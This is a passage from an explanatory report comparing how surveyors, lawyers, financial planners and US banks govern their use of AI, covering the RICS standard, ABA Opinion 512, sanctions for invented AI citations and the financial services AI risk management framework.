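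The firm then enters the software in a register of AI systems, with its purpose, the date of first use and the date of the next review. A separate risk register records each risk, its likelihood and impact, the plan for reducing it, how much of it the firm will accept, and a rating such as red, amber or green. One entry might be "Summary omits a break clause", rated red, with a plan for a surveyor to read the break provisions in every original lease. The people who decide on the firm's use of AI must review this register at least quarterly. The firm also needs a policy on responsibilities, human control and yearly training.

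A model can change between reviews. In its response to the consultation, RICS lists version control among the topics it added to the standard, but the term doesn't appear in the published text. If the supplier replaces the model the day after a quarterly review, the firm has no explicit duty to repeat its tests. The firm can cover this case by making any change of model a reason for an early review.

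Before using the software, the firm must tell the bank in writing when and for what purpose it will use AI. The contract between them must identify the stages that involve AI, any insurance cover for it, and how the bank can contest its use or seek redress. The contract must also explain how the bank can opt out, "if at all", so a firm may offer no opt-out if it makes that clear.

Uploading the leases requires more care. The firm may not upload private and confidential data without advance written consent from "affected stakeholders", and it must also take reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the risk is acceptable. RICS's *Client information note* mentions only the client's consent, but a lease may also contain a guarantor's home address, and the bank can't consent on the guarantor's behalf. Removing the names would help, but some break rights belong only to the original tenant, and software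 can't determine whether such a right still exists without information showing whether the tenant has changed. Replacing the names with consistent labels such as "Tenant A" would preserve that information.

The model's summary of one lease gives a rent of £200,000 a year for ten more years and mentions no break clause. *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement*, by Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, warns that software can miss how an unusual break clause affects the client. The surveyor reads the original lease and finds that the tenant can leave after three years. At a discount rate of 8%, ten yearly payments of £200,000 are worth about £1.34 million today, and three are worth about £0.52 million. The tenant may well stay, so the building's value doesn't fall by the whole difference, but more than £0.8 million of income that looked secure depends on the tenant's choice.

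The surveyor must write down a decision about the summary's reliability. It must cover her assumptions, each concern and the reason for it, whether anything could lessen the concern, and whether the summary is fit for its purpose. She might conclude that it is reliable for rents and review dates but not for break rights, which she took from the lease itself. A named and suitably qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise this decision and accept responsibility for the use of the output. If the firm finds an output unusable, it must tell the client in writing and give its reasons. Read literally, this rule requires the firm to write to the bank about every summary the surveyor discards, even if it never affected the valuation.

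When the bank sends 400 leases at once, the firm must check random samples of the summaries at regular intervals, but it doesn't need a written decision on each one. It remains accountable for every output. The standard doesn't define a high volume or set a sample size. Random checks can easily miss a rare error in the one lease that provides half the income, so the firm should also read the break clauses in the largest tenants' leases.

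If the bank later asks about the software, the firm must be able to explain in writing how it works, what its limitations are, how the firm checked the supplier, how it manages the risks and what it decided about reliability, but it doesn't have to explain why the model missed the clause.

Suppose the surveyor had relied on the summary and the bank had lent too much. RICS takes its standards into account when it decides whether a member acted with reasonable competence, and it expects courts to do the same. The law firm CMS expects the requirements to provide benchmarks for negligence claims (*RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors*, 2026). If the surveyor had not put a reliability decision in writing, RICS could establish that breach without working out how the model went wrong.

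### What the standard took from general principles

Most of the rules can be traced to aims in the general frameworks, although some of them narrow the aim a great deal.

| General principle | Rules for surveyors | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A named surveyor accepts responsibility; firms keep registers and policies | Whether anyone outside the firm checks the records |
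| Transparency and explainability | Clients learn about AI use in advance and can ask for more | Why a model produced a particular output |
| Privacy | Firms restrict access, train staff and limit uploads | Whose consent counts when a document concerns several people |
| Robustness and safety | Surveyors judge reliability; firms sample high-volume outputs | How much testing is enough, and how much error is too much |
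| Fairness | Members understand the risk of bias; firms assess and record it | Whether the tool makes larger errors for some groups or districts |
| Sustainability | Firms ask about environmental impact and consider what they learn | What impact would rule a tool out |
| Human oversight | Firms decide how human judgement controls the use of AI | When a person must be able to stop a system |

The fairness row is the weakest. A firm might list "bias" in its risk register every quarter while its valuation tool undervalues homes in one district for years. Surveyors have the sale prices, so a requirement to compare them with the tool's estimates in each district would reveal the problem.

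RICS gave reasons for several of its omissions. The working group thought compulsory third-party audits would cost too much and put firms off AI. It rejected a more risk-based approach as too subjective to enforce, and argued that the material impact test already confines the standard to high-risk uses. It also left out different levels of training for different members, and intellectual property, which it considered a commercial risk. These choices are defensible for a first edition, but the reason for not using ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is weaker. ISO charges for its publications, and the group had not obtained a copy.

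The standard also does not require surveyors to report AI errors to RICS or to one another, so if the same software omits break clauses at 30 firms, the pattern may go unnoticed.

A surveyor's duties also depend on their employer. RICS's *Key elements of the professional standard* indicates that some duties, such as due diligence on suppliers, fall on regulated firms. These firms are also responsible for the registers and the limits on uploads. About half of the members who answered the consultation worked outside regulated firms. A surveyor employed by an unregulated housebuilder must still understand AI's basic risks, judge the reliability of outputs and inform clients, but the standard does not require the housebuilder to keep a register.

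RICS deliberately kept technical detail out of the standard and planned to supply some of it separately. According to RICS's *AI in real estate valuation*, guidance for valuers was due to go out for consultation in the second quarter of 2026 and be published later that year. On 29 June, almost four months after the standard took effect, valuers on a RICS panel were still asking for practical help with data quality and liability (RICS, *Valuation PGP July 2026*, 2026).

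### How the ABA applied existing duties

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), explains what each of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct means for a lawyer who uses generative AI, without adding new rules. US states adapt the Model Rules into their own binding rules.

| Existing duty | What it means for generative AI |
|---|---|
| Competence | Understand what the particular tool can and can't do, and check its output as far as the tool and task require |
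| Confidentiality | Get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from its inputs |
| Communication | Tell clients who ask, and tell them unasked if the output will influence a significant decision, such as an assessment of how a case may end |
| Candour | Check citations and arguments before filing them, and correct false statements already made to the court |
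| Supervision | Set clear policies, train lawyers and other staff, and oversee outside suppliers |
| Fees | Charge only reasonable fees, and bill hourly clients for time actually spent |

The ABA is more specific about confidentiality than many general frameworks. It warns that a tool may reveal one client's information in an answer to someone else, including a colleague in the same firm who should not see it. The lawyer has to explain this risk well enough for the client to make an informed choice, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough.

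The treatment of fees has no counterpart in the RICS standard. Suppose a lawyer charges $400 an hour and used to spend five hours on a first draft of a pleading. With AI, she spends 15 minutes entering the facts and 45 minutes checking the draft. She may bill $400, not $2,000. She generally can't bill a client for learning a tool that she will also use for other clients. An unchanged flat fee may become unreasonable if the work takes far less time. Surveyors may face the same problem. Paul Beeston, a surveyor on a panel that RICS hosted in December 2025, thought AI could disrupt the profession's long-established way of charging for time.

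The opinion also discusses a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If she has tested the tool by reading a smaller set herself and found the summaries accurate, she may not have to read all the rest. The surveyors' standard would also require her to sample the later output and keep records. Her test could mislead her if the smaller set happened to contain no unusual clauses.

An ABA opinion is advisory. State courts and disciplinary authorities enforce each state's own rules and can disagree with the ABA. They can also act without waiting for new rules. In June 2023, a year before the opinion, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted invented cases from ChatGPT and then stood by them.

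### Invented citations in court

Fines, opinions and a good deal of publicity did not end the problem, even though the duty was clear. By early 2026, a public database had recorded more than 1,300 cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations, mostly in material submitted to courts, according to Sawhney and colleagues. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so this count doesn't establish what proportion of lawyers make the mistake.

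One of the most serious punishments was the indefinite suspension of a Cleveland lawyer. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she cited four non-existent cases in a brief against the city in 2025. The city's lawyers noticed within about two weeks. When the federal court told her to produce the cases, she sent 1,395 pages of other case law, and she did not admit using AI until the judge questioned her at a hearing. The court fined her $7,500 in October 2025, and the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her on 24 November 2026.

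The disciplinary board relied on ordinary rules against making legally unsupported arguments and disobeying a court, so it didn't need a definition of AI. But the suspension was also for neglecting other clients, one of whose cases had led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment. The suspension therefore doesn't show what penalty a lawyer would receive for four invented cases alone.

Federal judges have penalised other lawyers in different ways. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, their local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. In New York, a judge imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer responsible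 to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

Courts can enforce the old duties here because an invented case is easy to expose. The other side has a motive to look it up, and the judge can search for it too. A lease summary in a surveyor's file has no opposing party to check it, so if it omits a break clause, the error may stay hidden until the tenant leaves.

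### California's attempt to write AI into the rules

California first applied lawyers' existing duties to AI in practical guidance from November 2023. On 22 August 2025, the state's Supreme Court told the State Bar to consider adding principles from that guidance to the conduct rules, and to consider AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little or no human prompting. The first draft, from March 2026, would have required lawyers to verify every AI output, as the title of LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) indicates. Read literally, that could require a lawyer to check 20 AI-generated memo headings that they had rejected.

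The State Bar of California revised the draft after public comments. In the June version, set out in its *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawyers exercise professional judgement over all aspects of their use of technology. They must still verify that every authority they cite exists and that they have described it accurately, whether they are writing to a court, a client or someone else. The narrower duty is easier to obey and to enforce because whether an authority exists has a definite answer.

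The draft also clarifies the old rule on confidentiality, under which lawyers must not "reveal" client information. The old rule left unclear whether typing the information into a program counts as revealing it. Under the proposal, it does if this creates a substantial risk that the information will be used in a way inconsistent with the lawyer's duty. The lawyer has to consider whether the supplier keeps the data or trains models on it, how secure it is, and who else might gain access.

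All six of California's amendments revise the comments attached to the rules, and under those rules comments guide interpretation and are not a basis for discipline. Esquire Solutions' *California Ethics Panel Turns Up the Heat on Artificial Intelligence* therefore overstates the change when it describes the amendments as carrying disciplinary authority, unlike other states' advisory opinions. A lawyer who cites an invented case would still face a charge under the existing duty of candour, with the comment as evidence of what that duty means.

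### A narrower proposal in England and Wales

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil court procedure in England and Wales, considered whether lawyers should have to declare their use of AI. According to Whittaker in *Court documents and AI*, its working group proposed declarations mainly where AI has generated evidence that the court is to rely on. The council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) would not require lawyers to declare uses such as transcription and spell checking. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explains that, for written legal arguments, the group suggested lawyers' existing duties to the court may be enough.

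This division makes sense because a judge can look up the cases in a legal argument, but can't tell from a polished witness statement whether the witness remembered an event or a language model supplied it. With a declaration, the other side at least knows to ask. The consultation closed on 14 April 2026, and the final report was expected later in the year, according to Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*.

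### Guidance for financial planners

The Financial Planning Standards Board (FPSB) sets global standards for more than 236,000 certified financial planners. Like the ABA, it explained existing duties. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Planning* (2026) applies the eight principles of FPSB's code to AI, from putting the client first to diligence, and describes the oversight FPSB expects at each of six stages of a planner's work. For instance, when AI helps to estimate how much risk a client can tolerate, the planner should confirm the result in conversation, because a client who ticked "comfortable with losses" may need the money for a house next year.

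The planners' duties are sometimes broader than the surveyors' but less strictly worded. Planners should disclose "any use" of AI in serving clients, even in drafting messages, whereas surveyors need to disclose only uses with a material impact. Planners should also keep client data out of public AI tools. Almost all the guidance uses "should", even on confidentiality, where a planner could hardly have a good alternative to complying.

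The guidance is softly worded partly because FPSB's planners work under the laws of 29 territories. The soft wording also let FPSB cover products that act with little human involvement, such as automated investment services, without deciding exactly what a planner must check. FPSB's press release (2026) reports that two in three planners' firms use AI or plan to within a year. The guidance gives 64% as the share already using it, so that figure calls for caution.

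### Choosing between a standard and existing duties

Existing duties can be enforced sooner than new rules because they already apply on the day a new tool appears. The judge in New York could punish the misuse of ChatGPT within seven months of its release. RICS, by contrast, convened its working group in 2024, and its standard took effect in March 2026. But a body that starts by explaining existing duties may still end up in a slow rule-making process. California's second round of comments closed almost a year after the court's letter, and the amendments were still only proposals.

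A standard gives members clearer instructions on what to prepare. A surveyor can see from the list that she has no risk register, while a lawyer has to work out what "competence" requires for a particular tool. The standard is less clear about when it applies, since that depends on material impact. BTG Eddisons, a surveying firm, was still waiting to see what RICS would count as use and how it would monitor compliance.

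RICS can enforce its rules before anyone suffers a loss, if it asks to see firms' records. This is useful when mistakes stay hidden, but it tempts firms to focus on perfecting their paperwork. A firm could keep complete registers and still sign off summaries that nobody had checked against the leases. Existing duties, such as the duty not to mislead a court, govern the conduct itself, so they are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but enforcement usually begins after somebody has noticed the harm.

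Broad duties also stay relevant for longer. A lawyer's obligation not to deceive a judge will apply to any future system. The surveyors' standard avoids naming products, but it assumes that software produces an output and a surveyor then decides whether to rely on it. An AI agent might read a lease, email the tenant with a question and revise the valuation before the surveyor sees anything. RICS plans to review the standard regularly, and agents would be a good subject for the next review. Explanations of old duties also become outdated. California had to revise its 2023 guidance in May 2026, partly to cover agents.

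Existing duties are the better starting point for lawyers who appear in court, with new wording needed only where the old text leaves real doubt, as the word "reveal" does. Surveyors have more reason to want a separate standard, because banks and buyers rely on their work but cannot check it, and a written record may be the only way to find out what happened. The standard would suit small firms better with fewer registers and a compulsory accuracy test for each tool.

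Different kinds of work within a profession can call for different approaches. A lawyer who summarises leases for a property sale has no opponent searching for her mistakes, and her client may discover a missed break clause no sooner than the bank would. Bar associations could adopt the surveyors' written reliability decision for that kind of work. Financial planners face a similar problem, since a client may not learn for 20 years that a retirement projection was wrong. FPSB's guidance is a reasonable first step for them, but the ban on putting client data into public tools should already be a "must".

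## Adapting a general framework for an industry: banking

Many people who use AI in a bank have no professional body, unlike surveyors and lawyers, so guidance for banking mostly addresses the firm. American banks could already follow NIST's voluntary framework, but NIST wrote it for every industry. According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), many organisations believe they follow NIST's principles, but gaps appear when they apply those principles to large language models.

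In February 2026, financial firms and their regulators produced a version of NIST's framework for their industry, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. It keeps the structure of NIST's framework and adds 230 control objectives, which are results that a firm's internal safeguards should achieve and for which the firm keeps evidence.

### Who wrote the framework and what force it has

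The Treasury released the framework on 19 February 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026). FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) dates the document to 9 February.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* credits a partnership between two groups with helping to write the framework. According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, one group brings together 18 federal and state regulatory organisations, including the Federal Reserve Board, and the other is an industry council of more than 70 organisations, including JPMorganChase and Mastercard. Both groups named the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, as a co-author. The institute offers the framework free of charge.

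More than 100 financial institutions took part, from community banks and credit unions to insurers and multinational banks. NIST and other public agencies also contributed. The ICBA, a trade association for small banks, said it gave feedback throughout the drafting (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*). None of these accounts mentions a group that represents borrowers or other customers.

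The framework is not binding, although some descriptions suggest otherwise. FTI Consulting compares it to a "new regulatory sheriff", and American Banker describes it as "mandating" checks on suppliers and ways to shut systems down. The Treasury presented the project as practical help instead of prescriptive requirements. The Treasury also wanted to speed up the use of AI in finance, so the framework is partly a tool for promoting adoption.

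### The shared lexicon

The Treasury released an AI Lexicon on the same day. It defines terms such as "guardrails", "hallucination" and "prompt injection", which means slipping instructions into a model's input to make it misbehave. Its definitions come from academic publications, government documents and existing standards. Anjelica Dortch of the ICBA told Kuehner-Hebert that the lexicon is also for bank examiners, some of whom are still learning about the technology.

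Suppose a bank's contract requires a supplier to report every "hallucination" within 24 hours. The supplier may count only invented facts, while the bank also wants to hear about a real account balance that the system gave to the wrong customer. A common definition would expose this disagreement before anyone signs. But the lexicon states that it doesn't govern the interpretation of contracts or regulations or represent official Treasury views. ZwillGen therefore advises firms to adapt the definitions to each agreement.

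The shared vocabulary had already begun to diverge by the end of the year. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to an international consultation, the Cyber Risk Institute asked for a definition of "confabulation", an answer that is consistent and seems logical but is false. The institute considers this term more precise than "hallucination". In November 2026, the OCC issued its guide for examiners, which has a separate lexicon and uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A bank that wrote its policies in February's terms may now need a note telling staff which terms correspond.

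### Four stages of adoption

A bank starts with a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages. Each stage includes the objectives of the stages before it. The table combines KPMG's descriptions with FTI Consulting's figures.

| Stage | How the firm uses AI | Control objectives | Added at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Not in critical functions or business decisions | 21 | 21 |
| Minimal | Isolated tools for non-critical tasks | 126 | 105 |
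| Evolving | More widely, with some influence on outcomes but not on critical decisions | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | Autonomous decisions in critical functions, with sensitive data or the firm's own models | 230 | 37 |

The questionnaire covers six subjects: business impact, governance, how the firm deploys AI, its use of other companies' AI, its goals, and the sensitivity of its data. The bank starts with the six statements for the highest stage, Embedded, and works down until it reaches a stage where at least one statement is true. A single system that approves loans on its own can therefore place a bank in the Embedded stage, even if its staff otherwise work without AI.

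FTI Consulting considers a mid-sized bank with two uses of AI. A chatbot directs customers to help pages, and every employee has access to ChatGPT. The bank might place itself at the Minimal stage, but the consultants recommend choosing Evolving if in doubt, because someone may have put customer data into ChatGPT without telling anybody. Choosing Evolving adds 67 objectives, and consultancies have an interest in recommending it because they sell help with the extra work. Still, the advice seems right here because, in KPMG's summary, AI at the Minimal stage does not face customers, and this bank's chatbot does.

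The questionnaire assigns one stage to the whole firm, which is a crude way to describe risk. The OCC suggests that banks may instead classify each use by its possible consequences, how much authority the system has, and how closely people oversee it. By that standard, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A bank could combine the two approaches by using its stage to select the relevant objectives, then applying them more strictly to the payment program than to the drafting tool.

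### From a NIST subcategory to a bank's evidence

The financial framework adds control objectives as a fourth level below NIST's functions, categories and subcategories. KPMG shows how one control objective derives from the Govern function, and the last row of this table adds records a bank might keep.

| Level | What it calls for | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Function: Govern | The organisation has a culture of managing risk | NIST |
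| Category GV-1 | Its policies and practices for AI risks are in place, transparent and effective | NIST |
| Subcategory GV-1.1 | It understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that involve AI | NIST |
| Control objective GV-1.1.1 | It builds laws, contracts and industry requirements into its AI policies and operations, and verifies compliance as they change | The financial framework's authors |
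| Evidence | Records that show how the bank did this for a particular system | The bank |

Suppose the bank uses AI to recommend loan decisions. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to specific reasons when a lender refuses them. To show that it meets GV-1.1.1, the bank could keep:

- an entry in its register of laws that links the Act to the loan system and makes the head of consumer lending responsible
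- the procedure for refusal letters, with the date of each revision
- a quarterly comparison of 50 letters with the factors that the system actually used
- a record of what the bank did when four of those letters gave the wrong reason.

These items are invented, but the framework's reference guide, which is more than 400 pages long, gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence like these for each objective. In the loan example, the comparison of letters is more useful than the register and the procedure because it can reveal a failure.

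The control objective is more precise than NIST's subcategory, but it still doesn't identify a law or a person. KPMG describes the framework as "role-agnostic", and GV-1.1.1 refers only to "the organization". The bank had to specify the head of consumer lending, the Act and the 50 letters itself.

Objective GV-1.1.1 isn't specific to banking either, since a hospital could adopt it without changing a word. The same is true of the ten objectives that Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) summarises, which include a policy on acceptable uses of AI, a privacy assessment and the monitoring of suppliers' contracts. The article covers only objectives that lawyers can help with, so the other 220 may contain more about finance. But much of the adaptation seems to be in the format. The framework puts NIST's aims into lists of risks, controls and evidence, which bank auditors and examiners already use.

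That was a sensible choice for banks. A surveyor needs to know what to do with a doubtful lease summary, but a bank with hundreds of systems first needs to find out whether anybody is responsible for each one. The format still leaves each bank to choose a measure of fairness. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), firms also have to define their own thresholds for how explainable a system must be.

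### A small bank and a large one

A rural bank with 30 employees and no AI in its business decisions would have 21 objectives, while a national bank whose software approves loans without human involvement would have all 230. The framework is meant to let small firms concentrate on the controls that matter to them, and a quick start guide is available for firms at an early stage.

Most small banks may soon have more than 21 objectives to meet. Kuehner-Hebert reports that community banks are beginning to use tools such as Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT to summarise emails and draft documents. This seems to put them at the Minimal stage, which has 126 objectives. Some also use AI for daily reports on changes to customers' files, which may contain sensitive data, so these banks should check whether they have reached the Evolving stage.

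If the evidence for each objective takes one working day a year to maintain, the rural bank would need 21 days at the Initial stage and 126 at the Minimal stage. The 126 days are about half of one employee's working year, so the bank might have to hire someone once its staff start using a chatbot for emails. The national bank would need 230 days, and probably more in practice because it has to collect the evidence from many departments, but it has a compliance department to do this.

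The same objective can also require very different amounts of work. To meet the objective on acceptable use, the rural bank might write two pages that list the approved tools and forbid customer data in any others. The manager could go through them with all 30 employees in an afternoon. The national bank would need separate rules for lending, fraud and customer service, software that blocks unapproved tools, and someone to review exceptions. It would also need a tested way to shut down its loan system quickly, and staff who could process applications while the system was off.

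The number of objectives is therefore a poor measure of the burden. Allowing a small bank to meet several objectives with one short document would help it more than removing a few objectives.

### What gets in the way inside a bank

To answer the questionnaire, a bank has to know where it uses AI, and FTI Consulting points out that many banks don't. The framework includes building an inventory of AI systems as subcategory GV-1.6, which has six objectives. A bank therefore needs at least a rough inventory before it can find out which objectives apply to it, including those on building an inventory.

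A bank can easily list a chatbot that it bought and somebody manages. ChatGPT is harder to list because one employee may use it to polish a memo and another to summarise loan applications. The Cyber Risk Institute warns that employees may also get around official controls and use unapproved consumer tools. Managers may not hear about this "shadow AI" if they ask only for a list of approved software. Employees who expect a reprimand have little reason to admit using other tools, so a bank would probably learn more from an amnesty that lets staff report what they use without punishment.

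Responsibility is also divided among departments. FTI Consulting expects the work to involve legal, compliance, technology, purchasing, personnel and the board, some of which may not be used to working together. For the mid-sized bank's chatbot, the purchasing department might hold the contract, the technology department the performance figures, and customer service the complaints. If the supplier changes the model and complaints rise, each department has only part of the explanation. KPMG recommends that a bank set up a working group from across the firm before it opens the questionnaire. That should help, provided one member has the authority to suspend the chatbot.

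The law firm ZwillGen considers poor records a more common failure than poor technology, with companies unable to show who made a decision, on what basis, and after what testing. It gives no figures, and lawyers are more likely to see the cases in which records are missing. Still, records help a bank find and correct bad decisions about AI.

Kuehner-Hebert also reports a survey of 950 business leaders by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, in which bankers were among the least confident in their AI controls. Of the organisations with fully integrated AI, 58% reported revenue growth from it, compared with 15% of those still running pilots. A Grant Thornton partner attributes better results to strong governance. But these figures compare firms by how much AI they use, not how well they govern it, and a firm whose pilot makes money has a reason to expand it.

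### Two other forms of guidance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, chose a much shorter form. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reported on it in October. The practices in the FSB's consultation version included board oversight, the inclusion of AI in existing risk management, explainability, human oversight and cybersecurity. Firms could apply them in proportion to their size and the importance of each use of AI.

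The UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The FCA, which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, drew these examples from its contact with the industry, its supervisory work, and schemes in which it supports firms trying out AI.

The difference is easiest to see in a single problem. Suppose a supplier updates a bank's chatbot, and the new version no longer transfers customers to a member of staff when they can't pay their debts. The entries for the second and third forms are invented.

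| Form | What the bank might read | How the bank could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Control objectives | Evaluate suppliers, monitor performance in use, and have a procedure for incidents | An auditor checks that each exists and asks for the evidence |
| Sound practices | Firms include AI from suppliers in their risk management | A director asks who is responsible for the chatbot |
| Examples | Good: a lender replayed 200 old conversations after every update. Poor: a lender learned of a change from complaints | The chatbot's manager copies the test |

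The control list is the easiest of the three to audit, and if nobody monitors the chatbot, the omission shows up as an empty row. But the list doesn't specify which conversations the manager should test, and a director is unlikely to read 230 entries.

The list of 12 practices is short enough for a director to read before a meeting, and authorities in countries with different laws can all endorse it. But as with NIST's framework, two banks can follow the same practice in incompatible ways. Firms do need a way to turn such practices into daily controls, as the Cyber Risk Institute told the FSB, though the institute was promoting its own framework for the purpose.

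A short practice on explainability can leave a lot unsettled. The institute argued that firms may be unable to show exactly how an advanced model reached a decision, and that supervisors should rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the system may do. That is reasonable for a system that flags suspicious payments for an employee to investigate, but it is not enough for one used to decide loan applications, because applicants have a legal right to reasons and can't do much with a report on the model's average accuracy. A practice that covers both systems needs either an exception for loan decisions or a clear reference to the law.

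Examples are the most useful form for the person running the chatbot. They show what an adequate test looks like, and a regulator can add a new example without rewriting a standard. But they cover only problems the regulator has already seen. Firms that volunteer for a testing scheme may be more careful than other firms, although supervisory work should bring in some that don't volunteer. It can also be unclear what an example requires. A lender that replays 50 conversations instead of 200 may be testing too little, or it may have fewer customers.

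A bank can use all three together by giving the practices to its board, the objectives to its auditors and the examples to the managers of particular systems. Even then, the bank's inventory would cover only its own systems, so the bank could not use it to find out how many other firms depend on the same models. The Cyber Risk Institute warned the FSB that many firms may depend on the same few models, so that one failure could spread through the financial system.

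### Whether a long list leads to box-ticking

A bank given a list of 230 objectives may judge its progress by counting how many it has completed. Its managers might tell the board that the bank has completed 187 of its 193 objectives, or 97%. That percentage would mislead the board if the six missing objectives include monitoring the chatbot and shutting it down. A bank could also produce the four items of sample evidence that the guide lists for each objective without asking whether they suit its systems.

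The framework's defenders reply that it was never meant to work this way. KPMG stresses that the examples are illustrative and don't guarantee that a bank will satisfy a regulator or an auditor. It says firms should weigh the value of evidence against the cost of producing it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says the framework "is not a checklist". It expects examiners to ask which system enforces a control and what evidence shows that the control works, and thinks a bank will struggle if it can only point to a written policy.

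These replies describe how a conscientious bank would use the list. A busy bank still has an incentive to do less, and a longer list leaves less time for each entry. Automatic logs are better evidence than a policy, but they can also become a formality. If a log shows that a loan officer approved 300 recommendations in an hour, it proves that a person was involved, but the officer can't have read the files.

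A bank can reduce the danger by asking what each piece of evidence would look like if the control had failed. For example, a monthly count of attempts to upload customer data to unapproved tools would change if staff stopped obeying the acceptable use policy, but the policy document would look the same. Boards could also ask for the five most serious gaps instead of a completion rate.

### Whether a voluntary list stays voluntary

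The other common objection is that examiners will come to treat a voluntary list as the norm. Lowenstein Sandler predicted early in 2026 that the framework would become "examination scaffolding", as earlier guidance on information security had. ZwillGen also expected it to influence examinations, internal audits and contracts, even if no regulator formally adopted it.

A gap in official guidance made this more likely. The framework drew on SR 11-7, the long-standing US guidance on managing the risks of models. On 17 April 2026, two months after the framework came out, the Federal Reserve and the OCC replaced that guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) quotes the OCC's statement that the new version does not cover generative AI or AI agents. A bank with a chatbot therefore had the framework's detailed voluntary list but little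 official guidance.

Examiners have since received their own lists. In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The OCC followed in November with 16 components for examiners to consider.

The OCC tried to prevent its guide from becoming a set of rules. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks don't have to assess themselves against it and that it creates no enforceable standards. Examiners should also adjust their work to a bank's size and to the importance of each use. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), repeats these assurances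 but adds that the guide shows what examiners may consider, including testing, human oversight and supplier management. Banks will therefore prepare for questions on these topics even though the guide isn't binding.

The prediction was half right, since examiners now have structured lists for AI, but the OCC organised its guide around its own 16 components, not the 230 objectives. A bank that has worked through the objectives will have much of the evidence an OCC examiner might want, but in a different order and under different names.

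Pressure can also come from other companies and from customers. A large bank may copy the objectives into its questionnaire for suppliers, and a small software firm that wants the contract will have to comply. A customer who sues might cite the framework to show what a careful bank would have done. ZwillGen advises firms to resist the argument that the lexicon sets a binding standard of care, but expects people to use it as persuasive evidence.

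Some banks may welcome this because a known list is easier to prepare for than an examiner's personal views, and a small bank can cite its stage to explain why it has not done everything a national bank does. But a small bank also has fewer people who can argue that a particular objective doesn't apply. It should record its reasons when it leaves out an objective, as ZwillGen recommends. A note such as "We have no shutdown procedure for the email assistant because an employee reads every draft before sending it" takes a minute to write, and an examiner who disagrees then has to explain why.

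## Sharing a framework between regulators and practitioners

A bank and its examiner have less to argue about if people from both sides wrote the framework they use. Regulators know what they can enforce, and practitioners know how the work gets done on a busy day. A shared framework can also save a pharmacist or a software company from reconciling several versions of the same rule. But joint drafting has its own difficulties, and the group may not notice some of them until someone applies the finished text.

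### One word, several meanings

People in a drafting group can quickly agree on a word such as "privacy" because each of them gives it the meaning it has in their own job. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who develop, study or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. The interviewees included law enforcement officers, researchers, software developers and people from charities and companies. They all worked on the same problem, so indifference to it can't easily explain why they disagreed.

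The interviews revealed four moral outlooks, or "moral economies", which are shared ideas about what counts as good and responsible work.

| Outlook | Main worry | What it favours in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, agency and safety | Harm to the person the system is meant to help | Collecting little data and leaving people in control of it |
| Hidden exploitation and evidence | Failing to find a victim | Linking many sources of data to find patterns |
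| Commercial risk and compliance | Legal, financial or reputational damage to a company | Grading supply chains by risk |
| Validity and representation | False or one-sided claims about people | Checking what the data measure and asking the people concerned |

One participant, N, worked for an organisation whose chatbot helps possible victims of exploitation. N assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a quick-exit button. N saw privacy as protection from exposure, while E, who investigates trafficking on the dark web and elsewhere, saw it as handling data securely and lawfully after collecting it. "I only care about GDPR as I protect the data that I have," E said, referring to European data protection law.

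E and N could both sign a principle that "AI systems protect privacy". Suppose the group then has to decide whether a chatbot may keep encrypted IP addresses for 30 days. E might consider the encryption enough, while N would object to keeping the list at all.

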